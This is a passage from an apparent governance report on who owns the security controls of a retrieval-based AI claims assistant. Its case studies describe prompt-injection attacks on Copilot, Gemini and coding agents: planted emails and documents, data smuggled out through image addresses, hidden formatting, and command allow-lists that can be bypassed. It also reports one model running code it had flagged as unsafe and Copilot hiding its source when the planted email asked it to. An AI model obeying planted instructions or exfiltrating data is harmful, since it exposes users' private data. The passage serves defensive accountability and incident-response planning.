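Some decisions belong to no single department. For example, whether a home claims assistant may ever search injury files affects two heads of claims, the lawyers, the data protection officer and the people who built the index. A committee can bring them together before the product launches. Without one, technology managers may not consult everyone affected. Only 11% of the technology leaders in Deloitte's survey called legal, compliance and risk staff critical to their objectives. IANS reports that about half of organisations have set up an AI governance committee.

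Bansal objects that companies give AI governance to a committee instead of a person, which leaves nobody to answer for it. He tests whether a governance programme is real by asking when it last changed a decision, killed a feature, forced a model to be retrained or made someone wait, so a committee that has only ever approved things fails.

Committees are also slow. A group that meets monthly could have set a limit on how old the permissions in Brackwater's index may get, but it couldn't have responded to a live attack. A company that wants to keep its committee should make one member accountable and use the meetings to settle disputes.

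Appointing a chief AI officer gives the problem a named owner, but the officer may have conflicting goals. If the board judges the officer on how many departments use AI, every launch the officer delays will count against them, even though ordering delays is part of the job. The officer may also lack the means to act. The platform team's budget covers the filters and the application team's covers the tools, so the officer would have to persuade both teams unless the board gave the role money or a veto. HiddenLayer found that 91% of organisations had added AI security to their 2025 budgets, but more than 40% had given it less than 10% of the budget.

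### Three lines of risk management

Many banks and insurers divide their staff into people who run an activity and manage its risks, people who oversee those risks, and internal auditors, who check both and report to the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors published the current version of this scheme in 2020. EU law already requires insurers to have risk management, compliance and internal audit functions, so a company like Brackwater would not need a new department.

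Splitting responsibility among platform, risk and audit teams means that no team checks its own work. The platform team runs the nightly copy of permissions, risk staff ask how out of date a copied permission can get before it causes harm, and auditors later check a sample of documents to see whether the index matches the source. If someone had been responsible for asking how out of date permissions could get, they might have found the 17-hour gap in Nadia's case.

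However, the scheme doesn't settle who owns the problem. The head of claims, the platform team and the application team all run the activity, so they would all count as operating staff in their argument about the poisoned estimate. Security staff are also hard to place, because they shouldn't judge whether the injection filter works if they operate it.

Oversight can also become a formality. A risk officer who asks whether the assistant has access controls will be told yes, because staff have to sign in. She needs to know enough to ask whether the index stores each passage's permissions. A report hosted by IBM applies the three lines to AI agents, and its foreword notes that risk managers now use these systems as well as oversee them. Daily use may teach them something about an assistant's faults, but not how its index works.

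Risk staff also need the board to say how much risk it will accept, which managers call its risk appetite. Jeff Brown, who teaches for IANS, says the most common gap in AI governance is operating without one. Engineers can apply a rule that the assistant may not open web pages while a stranger's text is in its prompt, and auditors can test it, but a statement that Brackwater has "a low appetite for data loss" doesn't help engineers.

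Operating managers have the authority and money to change their own systems. Risk staff can object, and auditors can report, but neither can change the assistant. If Brackwater wants its risk staff to be able to stop a launch, the board has to give them that power explicitly.

### What Singapore asks of companies

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched a framework for AI agents in January 2026 and revised it in May. The framework covers how to divide this work inside a company. In the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), IMDA warns that responsibility can become diffuse when many people are involved in an agent's life cycle, and asks companies to define each party's duties, both internally and with suppliers. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* lists the internal parties as decision makers, product teams and cybersecurity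 teams. The framework is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

The three groups fit the business-owner arrangement best, with executives approving the product, its builders making it safe and security staff supporting them. Brackwater would still have to decide where the head of claims belongs, because she makes decisions about the mailbox but didn't decide to build the assistant.

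IMDA also gives duties to the people who use an agent, and asks companies to tell them what the agent can do, what data it can reach and what they are responsible for. Where staff approve the agent's work, IMDA recommends monitoring how often they override it and how quickly they respond. These figures would give a business owner an early sign that human review had stopped working, since a handler who approves every letter within two seconds probably isn't reading them.

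Financial companies face firmer expectations. On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued AI risk management guidelines for all financial institutions. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* reports that boards and senior managers must provide oversight with clear accountabilities, and that institutions remain accountable for AI from suppliers. If an institution can't bring a supplier's risk within its limits, it should consider restricting, suspending or replacing the service. The guidelines take effect in two stages, in October 2027 and October 2028.

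In November 2025, Singapore's financial regulator published a draft proposing dedicated cross-functional oversight for institutions with material AI risk, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore*. The final guidelines let a company use its existing structures if they provide adequate oversight and coordination. However, each institution must keep an inventory of its AI systems that includes the people accountable for them, as The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports. An insurer in Singapore could therefore do without an AI committee, but it would have to name the people accountable for its claims assistant.

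### Who would hold each control

The table applies the five arrangements to an assistant like Brackwater's. The entries show the likely result if the company makes no further decisions.

| Control | Security chief | Business owner | Gateway | Committee or chief AI officer | Three lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a source | Data owner, with security's consent | Business owner, after asking the data owner | Data owner | Committee or officer | Data owner, within limits from risk staff |
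| Running the permission filter | Platform team, to security's standard | Application team | Platform team | Whoever ran it before | Platform or application team |
| Limiting tools and web access | Application team, with security's consent | Application team | Application team for tools; platform team for web addresses | Application team | Application team, with risk staff reviewing |
| Testing with attacks | Security staff | Application team, with security advising | Platform team, for the gateway only | Nobody by default | Application team, with risk staff reviewing |
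| Paying for controls | Security budget | Product budget | Central IT budget | Existing departmental budgets | Each department's own budget |

No survey has compared the arrangements by how many attacks or leaks followed, so the choice among them rests on reasoning about control and incentives. On that basis, the business owner is the best single choice to be responsible for the overall outcome, because that person has a budget and can remove a dangerous feature. This is safe only if the platform team runs the shared permission filter and people outside the product team test the assistant. A small company with two or three assistants may not need a gateway, and its security staff could check each filter by hand.

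### Who can stop the assistant

In ISACA's poll, 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system during a security incident, and 32% thought it could do so within an hour. KBI.Media's *AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and ROI, ISACA Research Find* adds that 39% didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding its AI. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* argues that a company is less resilient than its policies suggest if it doesn't know who can halt an AI process, under what conditions and how fast.

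Someone other than the person who answers for the assistant can have the power to stop it. Suppose the security engineer on duty at Brackwater sees the assistant requesting an unfamiliar web address at 07:30, while the business owner is on a flight. Using invented figures, suppose also that turning off the assistant for a morning would cost about £2,000 in lost time and a leak would cost £1 million. If switching it off would prevent the leak, doing so is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack is above 0.2%. If the engineer has to reach the business owner first, the leak may happen before the assistant is switched off.

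Deloitte advises companies to decide in advance which events should trigger a pause. Brackwater could let the engineer turn off web access or the whole assistant without asking permission, and require the business owner's approval to turn either back on. The engineer would need a written promise that a false alarm won't count against him. The business owner would need a record of every pause, because frequent false alarms would give handlers a reason to go back to copying claims into a public chatbot.

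## What have incidents and security tests shown about the gaps?

Brackwater is invented, but security researchers have carried out very similar attacks on AI products that many companies use. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 have enough of a public record to compare who controlled the way in, which control failed, who could have stopped the attack, who fixed the flaw, and what the customer could have done alone. All four were demonstrations by researchers, and the published accounts contain no reports of criminals using the same flaws.

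### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their mail, files and chats. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, which sold protection for AI systems, found that anyone who could email an employee could make Copilot send out that employee's data. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that the attack worked when the employee asked Copilot a question that made its search retrieve the email, even if they hadn't opened it.

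The attack got past four safeguards:

- **Filter for planted instructions.** The email read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the filter let it through.
- **Removal of outside links.** Microsoft stripped outside links from Copilot's answers, but its software missed a less common way of writing them.
- **Approved addresses.** The email made Copilot put the stolen data in the address of a picture, which a browser loads automatically. Microsoft allowed pictures only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any page on request. That service passed the data to the attacker.
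- **Source references.** Copilot normally shows which documents it used. The email asked its reader not to mention it, and Copilot left it out.

The researchers also had to get the email into the search results. They wrote one long message with headings on many subjects employees ask about, so that after the pipeline split it into passages, at least one would match a likely question.

The Teams service matters for Brackwater because a list of approved web addresses was probably its easiest protection against the kitchen-floor attack. Such a list fails if any service on it forwards requests elsewhere, so the platform team would have to check for that whenever it adds an address.

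According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft corrected the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Customers learned of it in June, when Microsoft published an advisory. Ravia knew of no setting or user behaviour that could have prevented the attack. Reddy and Gujral write that the patches reportedly added options to stop Copilot using outside messages in some contexts. Before the patches, customers could only limit the damage by tightening file permissions, since Copilot could reach only what the employee could.

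### GeminiJack

Google's Gemini Enterprise also searches a company's mail, calendars and documents. Noma Security showed in 2025 that an outsider could plant instructions in a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email. When an employee made an ordinary request, such as asking to see budgets, Gemini retrieved the planted text and searched the company's data for whatever that text specified. The results leaked through the web address of an image, as in EchoLeak.

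Gemini Enterprise customers had more control over the route the attack used than Copilot customers did. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* quotes Noma's explanation that companies choose in advance which sources the system can search, and it can then use them to answer any user's question. A company could have left out email and shared documents. But employees want to search those sources, and a company that followed Google's instructions had no reason to think that connecting them would let strangers direct the search.

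Google confirmed that Noma had described the Gemini Enterprise flaw accurately and said it had fixed the problem, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*. Noma reported the flaw in June 2025, by most accounts, and Google finished the fix by November. Google separated Vertex AI Search, a related search product, from Gemini Enterprise and changed how both work with their indexes.

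Customers can't tell how much Google's fix for GeminiJack covers. Noma's post says the fix addresses the confusion between instructions and content, which would be remarkable because no current model reliably separates the two. But Noma's research lead, Sasi Levi, told SC Media in *Google addresses 'GeminiJack' exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* that Google hadn't disclosed the technical details and that he didn't know what it had changed. Customers have to test whether a reworded attack would still succeed.

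### McKinsey's Lilli

The consulting firm McKinsey built an assistant, Lilli, which searches more than 100,000 internal documents. On 28 February 2026 an AI agent run by CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated attack testing, broke into the database behind Lilli. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* says the agent started with only a domain name. The agent found public documentation for over 200 endpoints, the addresses at which Lilli's software accepted requests, and 22 of them didn't require a sign-in.

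One of the 22 wrote users' searches to the database. Its programmers had handled the search text safely but inserted field names directly into the database command, so an attacker could put a command in a field name (an SQL injection). The attack used no instructions planted in documents and did not depend on the choice of model.

According to CodeWall, the agent could read 46.5 million chat messages and 3.68 million passages that Lilli's search used. It could also write to the database, which held Lilli's standing instructions. CodeWall did not change these instructions, but a single command could have altered how Lilli answered McKinsey's consultants, for example by removing its safeguards or skewing its advice.

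The scale of the breach is in dispute. A McKinsey spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that an investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else had accessed client data. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform. Here’s what holds up* (2026), an independent commentary, finds the flaw credible but notes that CodeWall didn't separate what its agent could have reached from what it opened or copied. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof of its totals. Both companies could be telling the truth, because CodeWall counted the data its agent could reach, while McKinsey was reporting whether investigators found that anyone had accessed client data.

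They may also differ on whether the test was authorised. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, says that McKinsey's public policy on reporting flaws counted as permission. According to the commentary, such a policy doesn't give blanket permission to explore a live database, and nobody has confirmed whether Lilli was within its scope.

McKinsey could have prevented all of this on its own, and it fixed the endpoints a day after CodeWall's email. But the flaw had existed for more than two years, and Price says that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed it. The case adds two tasks for any company that builds its own assistant. Someone has to check that the index can be reached only through the permission filter, because a filter can't protect passages in an open database, where McKinsey had 3.68 million. Someone also has to protect the standing instructions. The application team writes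 them and a database administrator may store them, so each could assume that the other is protecting them. The commentary recommends version records, integrity checks and monitoring, which the application team could set up by keeping the approved text somewhere that the live system can read but not change.

### ReLeak

In December 2026 the EchoLeak researchers, who had since moved to Cato Networks, published three more ways to steal data through Copilot with an email. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the researchers found them by having AI agents write and test attacks. Microsoft's filter for planted instructions again failed to stop the emails.

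The attacks differed in how they got the data out. In one, Copilot put data in a picture's address, and Bing, Microsoft's search engine, fetched the picture and forwarded the data. In another, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a malicious address, which Microsoft's background software then opened. In the last, the researchers got around the network restrictions on the isolated environment where Copilot runs code.

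Microsoft patched the three flaws between September and November. Only one had a full public record when the researchers published, so a customer who relied on the public database of flaws would have known of only that one. The researchers knew of no affected customers. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) nevertheless has a headline about a "campaign" to steal data from victims, and a risk manager who read only that headline would think criminals were already carrying out attacks.

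ReLeak suggests that Microsoft fixed the route EchoLeak used to send data out but left others open. This is an inference made without inside knowledge, but it fits the researchers' complaint that the industry has made too little progress. The supplier of a large product has many services that fetch web addresses for ordinary reasons, and different teams probably run them. A team that builds a preview service may not know that an AI assistant can pass it an address containing someone's salary.

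Customers can also misjudge how data can leave a system. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* demonstrates an attack that made Rovo, the assistant in Atlassian's workplace software, send out work tickets and internal documents despite organisation-level controls on web search. An administrator who had used those controls could reasonably have believed that the assistant could not send data out.

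### Who could have stopped each attack

| Question | EchoLeak | GeminiJack | Lilli | ReLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the way in? | Customer's mailbox, open to any sender | Customer, which chose the sources | McKinsey | Customer's mailbox, open to any sender |
| What failed? | Injection filter, link removal, approved addresses | Separation of retrieved text from instructions; control of pictures in answers | Sign-in checks, database code, protection of standing instructions | Injection filter, limits on outgoing requests |
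| Who could have stopped it? | Microsoft | Google; customer in part | McKinsey | Microsoft |
| Who fixed it? | Microsoft, about four months after the report | Google, about five months after the report | McKinsey, one day after the report | Microsoft, September to November 2026 |
| What could the customer do alone? | Reduce what each employee can read | Connect fewer sources | Everything | Reduce what each employee can read |

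With the packaged products, the customer controlled the entry point, such as a mailbox, and the supplier controlled almost everything after it. This supports the part of CoSAI's table that makes the developer accountable for retrieved text in packaged software, because the customer can't answer for how the supplier's assistant handles that text.

The suppliers also knew for months about flaws that their customers didn't know about. Keeping a flaw secret until it is repaired avoids helping attackers, but it leaves customers with only the measures they would take anyway, such as cleaning up permissions, limiting sources and keeping their most sensitive files out of the assistant's reach. In *CVE-2026-42824*, an advisory on another Copilot flaw, Microsoft tells users that there is nothing for them to do and that it published the notice for transparency. Customers then have no reason to ask whether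 the flaw exposed anything before the repair.

Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed EchoLeak affected no customers. Microsoft is in the best position to know, because its own service would have forwarded the stolen data, while the employee would have seen at most a picture that failed to load. The confirmation is only mildly reassuring, because customers have to rely on Microsoft's search of its own records.

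Published cases also give a skewed picture of where failures occur. Researchers get more attention for a flaw in Copilot than for one in a mid-sized insurer's claims assistant, and most insurers don't invite outsiders to attack their systems. Brackwater's assistant has weaknesses found in both Copilot and Lilli, because it reads strangers' mail as Copilot does and, like Lilli, has no outside supplier who will repair the whole system.

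### When a supplier rejects the finding

Microsoft and Google treated the attacks above as vulnerabilities, so they were recorded, assigned an owner and fixed. Other findings have not been treated as vulnerabilities.

In September 2025 the security company FireTail told Google that Gemini would follow instructions written in invisible characters, for example in a calendar invitation. Google took no action because it said an attacker could exploit this only by tricking a person (social engineering). FireTail published the finding and argued that an assistant connected to someone's inbox could act on a hidden command by itself.

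The following month the researcher Johann Rehberger reported that a planted document could make Anthropic's Claude upload a user's conversations to an attacker's Anthropic account. The upload went through Anthropic's own address, which the default network settings allowed. Anthropic closed the report within about an hour, saying the problem was a model safety issue and therefore out of scope. Rehberger argued that it was a security issue because it involved a deliberate attack rather than an accident. Anthropic then said that such leaks were in scope and that it had closed the report by mistake.

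In February 2026 the security company LayerX showed that a calendar entry could lead Claude's desktop app to run an attacker's code if the user had installed certain extensions. Anthropic said this fell outside its threat model, since users choose the extensions and grant them permissions. LayerX objected that the app passed text from a low-risk source to a tool with full control of the computer, with no barrier between them.

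Google's reason is good when a person has to copy suspicious text into a chatbot, but weak for retrieval, where the search copies the text and nobody has to be tricked. The argument about permissions is stronger, since a supplier can't stop customers from combining tools dangerously. But a user who approves a calendar tool has agreed to let the assistant read the calendar, and probably hasn't considered that anyone who can send an invitation can then add text to the assistant's prompt.

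It is hard for suppliers to call every successful injection a vulnerability, because a vulnerability normally has a fix and nobody can fix a model so that it never follows planted text. The old categories in public vulnerability records also fit injection badly. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, the entry for EchoLeak, classifies the flaw as a failure to neutralise special elements in text. That describes the trick with the links well enough, but not the instructions in the email, which were ordinary English.

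Ravia proposes a narrower category, the "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He argues that programmers made similar progress with memory errors by naming one particular kind, which let them build a defence against it. With this category, a supplier could accept a report about data crossing a boundary without promising that the model will ignore all planted text. The category would leave out cases like the wrong payout limit, where planted text changes an answer but no private data moves.

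When a supplier rejects a finding, the customer gets no advisory and no date for a fix. The customer has to learn about the problem from a researcher's blog, decide whether it is exposed, and then switch off the feature, remove the source or accept the risk. Few companies have given anyone the job of reading those blogs. Before signing, a buyer can ask whether the supplier accepts reports of prompt injection that leaks data, and try to get the answer into the contract.

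### Penetration tests of two agent products

In a penetration test, a company lets specialists attack its system to find weaknesses. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports two such tests that IBM Research ran in 2025 on commercial AI products whose code isn't public. The researchers wanted to know whether stricter coding standards and reviews had made these products safer than open-source ones, but found the same kinds of weakness.

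One product was an assistant that helped programmers fix bugs. Users reported bugs on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the owner of the code added a tag to assign a bug to the assistant. Anyone allowed to report a bug could therefore plant instructions. The testers hid theirs in formatting that the web page didn't display, so the owner approved a report that looked harmless. The assistant could run only commands on an approved list, but some of those had little-known features that could start any other command. The testers used these features to take control of the machine and found that they could access copies of other customers' code.

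The assistant's public replies explained failed attempts in enough detail that an attacker could practise on their own projects until something worked. The company's monitoring raised no alarm, since the activity came from a trusted internal service, and the assistant's reasoning and actions were not always logged.

The developers had relied on the owner's approval. They told the testers that anyone who tagged a report was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". The testers answered that people can't consent to instructions they can't see. Brackwater's clerk was in the same position when she filed the repair estimate.

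The other product let users build and publish their own chatbots. It ran users' code with few restrictions because its developers expected users to add protections before deploying a chatbot. When the testers asked for code that would open a connection to an outside machine, the model flagged the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. A separate feature for trying out tools bypassed the model. Data also stayed on the machine between sessions, so one user might have found another's data.

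Eykholt and colleagues at IBM conclude that developers often delegate security to the model, through vague prompts, or to end users who can't fully judge the risk. The two tests support the point about users better than the point about the model, because both teams relied on someone downstream to be careful. The tests can't show how common such delegation is, and the IBM researchers don't present their conclusion as a measurement.

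Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed the code of OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, as of February 2026. Its developers had added many protections, but users have to set permissions at several levels that override one another in complicated ways. By default, the main session also runs with the user's full access to the computer. Planted text could in theory make the assistant turn off the protections by changing its own settings. Eykholt and colleagues want ready-made tools, such as secure environments that a developer can add with a simple command, so that fewer people have to be security experts. Such tools are a sensible way to run code safely, but each company would still have to set its own access rules.

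### Recurring gaps

The same four gaps appear in products from large suppliers, in a system that a wealthy company built for itself, and at Brackwater.

| Gap | Where it appeared | At Brackwater | Question that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A control with no owner | Lilli's standing instructions were in a database that an attacker could change through the search feature | No team removed hidden text from claims mail | Whose name is beside this control? |
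| An owner without authority | Copilot's customers owned their mailboxes but had no setting that would have stopped EchoLeak | The head of claims couldn't limit what the assistant did with her mail | Can this person change or stop the thing they answer for? |
| A handover that nobody checks | The chatbot builder's developers expected users to add protections; GeminiJack's finder doesn't know what Google changed | The application team assumed that text from the company index had been vetted | When did the receiving team last test what it was given? |
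| Detection that nobody was assigned | Monitoring ignored the bug-fixing assistant because it was an internal service; McKinsey's tests missed a flaw for two years | Nobody watched the web addresses that the assistant requested | Who gets the alert, and what would trigger it? |

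## What would a complete allocation look like for one system?

Brackwater can look for these gaps before an attack by giving each control one accountable person and deciding what record would prove that the control works. The table below does this for the claims assistant, though another insurer could reasonably assign several of the controls to different people. It assumes that the executive who approved the assistant is now its business owner, with a budget and the power to remove features, and that the platform team runs one permission filter for the whole company.

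| Task | Accountable | Does the work | Record that proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a source | Owner of the source; business owner for the web | Platform engineers, who connect only approved sources | Signed entry in the register of sources, listing the assistant's tools on that date |
| Set permissions | Owner of the source | Administrators in the owner's department | Signed review, every quarter, of who has access |
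| Copy permissions to the index | Head of platform | Platform engineers | Daily comparison of sample passages with their originals, showing the longest delay |
| Clean and label content | Head of platform | Platform engineers | Weekly results for test files that contain hidden text |
| Filter each search by user | Head of platform | Platform engineers run the filter; developers pass on the handler's identity | Log of what each search returned; weekly test from an account with no right to injury files |
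| Choose and re-test the model | Head of the model team | Model team, on a copy of the assistant that developers supply | Test report for each version, with the number of attempts and techniques |
| Limit outbound actions | Head of the application team | Developers restrict the tools; platform engineers block addresses | Current list of tools and addresses; result of a test request to a forbidden address |
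| Log searches and actions | Head of the application team | Developers and platform engineers | One old answer a month that security staff reconstruct from the logs alone |
| Detect attacks | Head of security | Engineer on duty | Time taken to notice each staged attack |
| Shut the assistant down | Head of security | Engineer on duty, without asking permission | Timed drill every quarter |
| Notify those affected | Head of legal | Communications staff, with the data protection officer's advice | Draft notices; log of when the company learned of each leak |
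| Accept residual risk | Business owner | Security staff, who describe the risk | Signed statement with test results and an expiry date |

Permissions have two rows because the head of injury claims sets them and the head of platform has to copy them in time. The head of legal is accountable for notifying people because the data protection officer's job under the GDPR is to monitor the company's compliance, and an officer who also ran the notices would be checking their own work.

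Most of the other records depend on the logs. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) lists the fields investigators need, including the time, the user's identity, the prompt, the answer, the model version, the documents retrieved and the tools called. The list of retrieved documents would have let Brackwater trace a strange web request in May back to the estimate that arrived in March. CoSAI also wants companies to keep the raw answers, because a model may not give the same answer twice.

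A log of full prompts and answers also contains medical notes, though, and anyone who can read it can get around the filter. Brackwater would have to guard the log as strictly as the injury files and delete old entries. Deletion can also remove useful evidence. The estimate sat in the index for five weeks, so a 30-day log would already have lost the record of its arrival.

Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace every consequential agent action to a person, check that it stayed within what that person delegated, and challenge it afterwards. They found few documented systems that reliably allow all three. The record of outbound actions should therefore name the handler whose question led to each web request, so investigators can compare the request with what she asked for.

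### Published role tables

OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) includes an example RACI chart organised by job. The product owner, for instance, weighs the effect on the business, and the head of the business unit is accountable. None of the nine rows is for the owner of a body of content. A chart organised by job also can't show that nobody runs a control, because every job has a row whether or not anyone removes hidden text from claims mail. A chart organised by task would show the missing owner as an empty cell.

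*AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposed design for governing AI across a company, lists three or four likely owners for each capability. Retrieval that checks the user's identity, for example, goes to the identity, data governance and AI platform teams. These lists are realistic about who does the work, but copying them into the accountable column would recreate the "shared" cell. The Cloud Security Alliance has also published a model that assigns RACI roles for data protection, model security and vulnerability handling.

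No company appears to have published a comparison of its incidents before and after adopting such a table. Sure describes *AGL-1* as a reference model rather than an empirical benchmark. In *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, Chuvala (2026) tried to apply CoSAI's framework to a single supplier and said nobody had written such a piece before.

The nearest thing to evidence from practice comes from Robert Saul, who runs the AWS team that helps customers during security incidents. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2025) says the teams that respond fastest when AI is involved prepared better, without having more tools or people. They had already sorted out software accounts, record collection and containment decisions. This is a practitioner's impression, and well-prepared teams may also be faster for other reasons.

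### The attack traced twice

The case for the table therefore rests on reasoning, and the kitchen-floor attack is a fair test of it. Suppose that in March Brackwater had either the full table above or a version with "shared" in the disputed cells (cleaning, filtering, outbound limits and detection). To make the test harder, suppose the attacker hides the text with an altered font that the cleaning step misses.

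| Moment | "Shared" in the disputed cells | One accountable person per row |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate arrives | The claims and platform teams each expect the other to check it. The text enters the index unlabelled | The cleaning step misses the font trick. The text enters the index with a label saying that a stranger wrote it |
| A handler asks about kitchen floors | The search returns the estimate | The search returns the estimate |
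| The model reads it | It follows the hidden instructions | It follows the hidden instructions |
| The assistant looks for other claimants' details | The application sends the handler's identity, but the search ignores it. Medical notes enter the prompt | The limits on strangers' text block the search. If they failed, the filter would still withhold the medical notes |
| The assistant requests the attacker's page | No team keeps a list of approved addresses, so the data leaves | The request fails |
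| Someone notices | A claimant complains in July | The failed request alerts the engineer on duty, who turns off web access |

The controls stopped the attack in the right-hand column, which names alone would not have done. Teams with "shared" in four cells could have built the same controls if they had happened to cooperate. But when every cell names an owner, someone can ask that person for a record before anything goes wrong. If an auditor had asked in April for the test request to a forbidden address, the head of the application team would have had to produce it or admit that no such test existed. With "shared" in the cell, the auditor would not have known whom to ask.

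Under either table, the model follows the planted text, an estimate that stated a false payout limit in plain view would still get through, and the claimants have the same rights against the company.

A labelling error would also remove much of the difference. If the pipeline had marked the estimate as an internal note, the assistant could have collected home claims and sent them to any approved address that forwards requests, as the Teams service did in EchoLeak.

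### Once the alarm goes off

Published guides disagree about who may take a model offline. CoSAI's incident framework makes an incident commander accountable for declaring the incident, taking the model offline and writing the review afterwards. An AI engineer investigates, and the legal department is accountable for external communications. OWASP gives the decision on a kill switch to a "model governance lead", who also checks documentation and versions.

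CoSAI's responsibility framework ties the authority to stop an agent to the severity of the problem. Senior operations staff may pause an agent after a policy breach, the incident commander may halt it after a safety violation, and the security chief or an executive orders an emergency shutdown. This makes sense for systems that are disruptive to stop, but stopping Brackwater's assistant causes little disruption, so the engineer on duty can do it without waiting for anyone.

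The engineer first needs an alert, and standard ones may not help. OWASP's examples include alerts for more than 50 failed content checks from one internet address in ten minutes, and for the transfer of a large model file out of the company. The kitchen-floor attack would have triggered neither, because a known employee asked one ordinary question. Brackwater needs its own alerts, such as one for any request to an unapproved address. OWASP advises linking each alert to written instructions that name the person on call, the evidence to gather and the steps for the first hour.

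CoSAI advises making forensic copies, including a copy of the index, before containment. The platform engineers would therefore copy the index first, even though the head of claims would probably want to delete the poisoned estimate immediately. They would then stop searches from returning anything from the mailbox, remove the estimate, and look for others like it. Until they finish, handlers can't ask the assistant about claimants' letters, but they can still open the letters in the claims system.

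OWASP scores an incident on several kinds of impact and uses the highest score. Leaked medical notes would therefore make an incident critical even if the assistant otherwise worked perfectly. OWASP's example targets for a critical incident are to contain it within 15 minutes, remove the cause within four hours and restore service within eight.

The GDPR also gives Brackwater 72 hours to tell the regulator once it knows of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Under the table with "shared" cells, the four teams could spend most of that time deciding who should investigate.

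Few companies seem ready for this. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues write in *When the Playbook Breaks* that very few security organisations have a documented response to a successful prompt injection against a working assistant. In ISACA's poll, 43% of respondents were completely or fairly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to its leaders or regulators.

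### Four events that strain the table

An allocation that fits the assistant on launch day can stop fitting it within months. Suppose the application team adds a connector to the repairers' portal so the assistant can message repairers. The portal's owner signs the register, and the platform engineers connect the portal. But the head of claims approved the use of home claims, which contain bank details, when the assistant couldn't send messages to anyone. Each approval was reasonable, but together they made it possible for the assistant to send bank details to repairers. Brackwater can fix this by making the business owner's signed statement expire whenever anyone adds a source or a tool, and by asking content owners for approval again whenever the assistant gains a new way to send out their content.

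Next, the model provider releases a new version. The model team runs 300 planted documents through a copy of the assistant. The old version followed one of them, and the new version follows four. The increase could be due to chance, because if the versions were equally resistant, the new one would still account for at least four of the five successful attacks about 19% of the time. The head of the model team can keep the old version while her staff run more tests.

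She loses that power if the provider retires the old version on a fixed date. The business owner must then choose between the new model, another supplier and an assistant without web access. His signed statement should set the highest acceptable attack success rate in advance, because the pressure to carry on will be strong as the deadline approaches.

The table needs a thirteenth row for removing what the assistant has saved, which matters when staff change jobs. Suppose the search now looks up staff groups with each question, so Nadia loses access to injury files as soon as she moves to sales. The summaries in her old chats remain, and nobody in the table is responsible for them. Brackwater should assign the new row to the head of the application team, whose developers store the chats.

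Accountable people also change jobs, and if the head of claims leaves, the register will still have her name on it. OWASP recommends a backup for every contact and regular reviews of the chart. Brackwater could also require her successor to sign each approval again within a month, and have the platform team disconnect any source the successor doesn't approve.

Brackwater can't resolve the last event by itself. A researcher shows that the agent software Brackwater bought follows instructions planted in calendar invitations, and the supplier refuses to change anything, saying that customers choose their own connections. OWASP's chart makes the supplier's contact person accountable for the patch, but Brackwater has no authority over another company's employee.

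No alert will show such a refusal, so the head of security's detection row should include reading suppliers' notices and researchers' reports. She takes the refusal to the business owner, who must accept the risk in writing if he keeps the software. The flaw remains, but there is now a record of who accepted the risk and when. CoSAI also wants contracts to define each supplier's role in an incident, and those contracts could at least require suppliers to hand over their logs.

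### Objections to the table

The person accountable for a row rarely controls everything it depends on. The head of platform is accountable for the permission filter, but the filter fails if an application sends the wrong identity, and the application's developers don't work for her. She therefore needs the power to refuse requests, such as by having the filter return nothing to any application that doesn't prove which handler is asking. The developers then have to fix the application before it works. The heads of security and the application team can similarly switch off the assistant or remove a tool.

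This answer doesn't extend to the model, because nobody at Brackwater controls its training. For the model, the business owner can be held accountable only for the decision to keep using it.

Naming a single accountable person can also encourage people to hide problems. CoSAI recommends a review within one or two weeks of resolving an incident, focused on improvements rather than blame. That is hard to do if managers punish whoever is listed as accountable. Naming one person works if the directors see accountability as a duty to explain and fix problems, and if they treat someone who reports a failed test better than someone whose records are missing.

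Companies may also fill in a long table once, for an audit, and never open it again. No one at Brackwater answers for more than three of the thirteen rows, so each person can work from a short list. An internal auditor could pick three rows every quarter and ask for their records the same day. If nobody can produce a record, the company should treat the control as missing. Sure suggests a score from 0, for a control that nobody can see, to 3, for one that the whole company can reuse. Brackwater would have scored 0 on most rows in March. If the company could maintain only four rows, the best choices would be the permission filter, the outbound limits, the shutdown and risk acceptance, because they still matter when planted text gets through.

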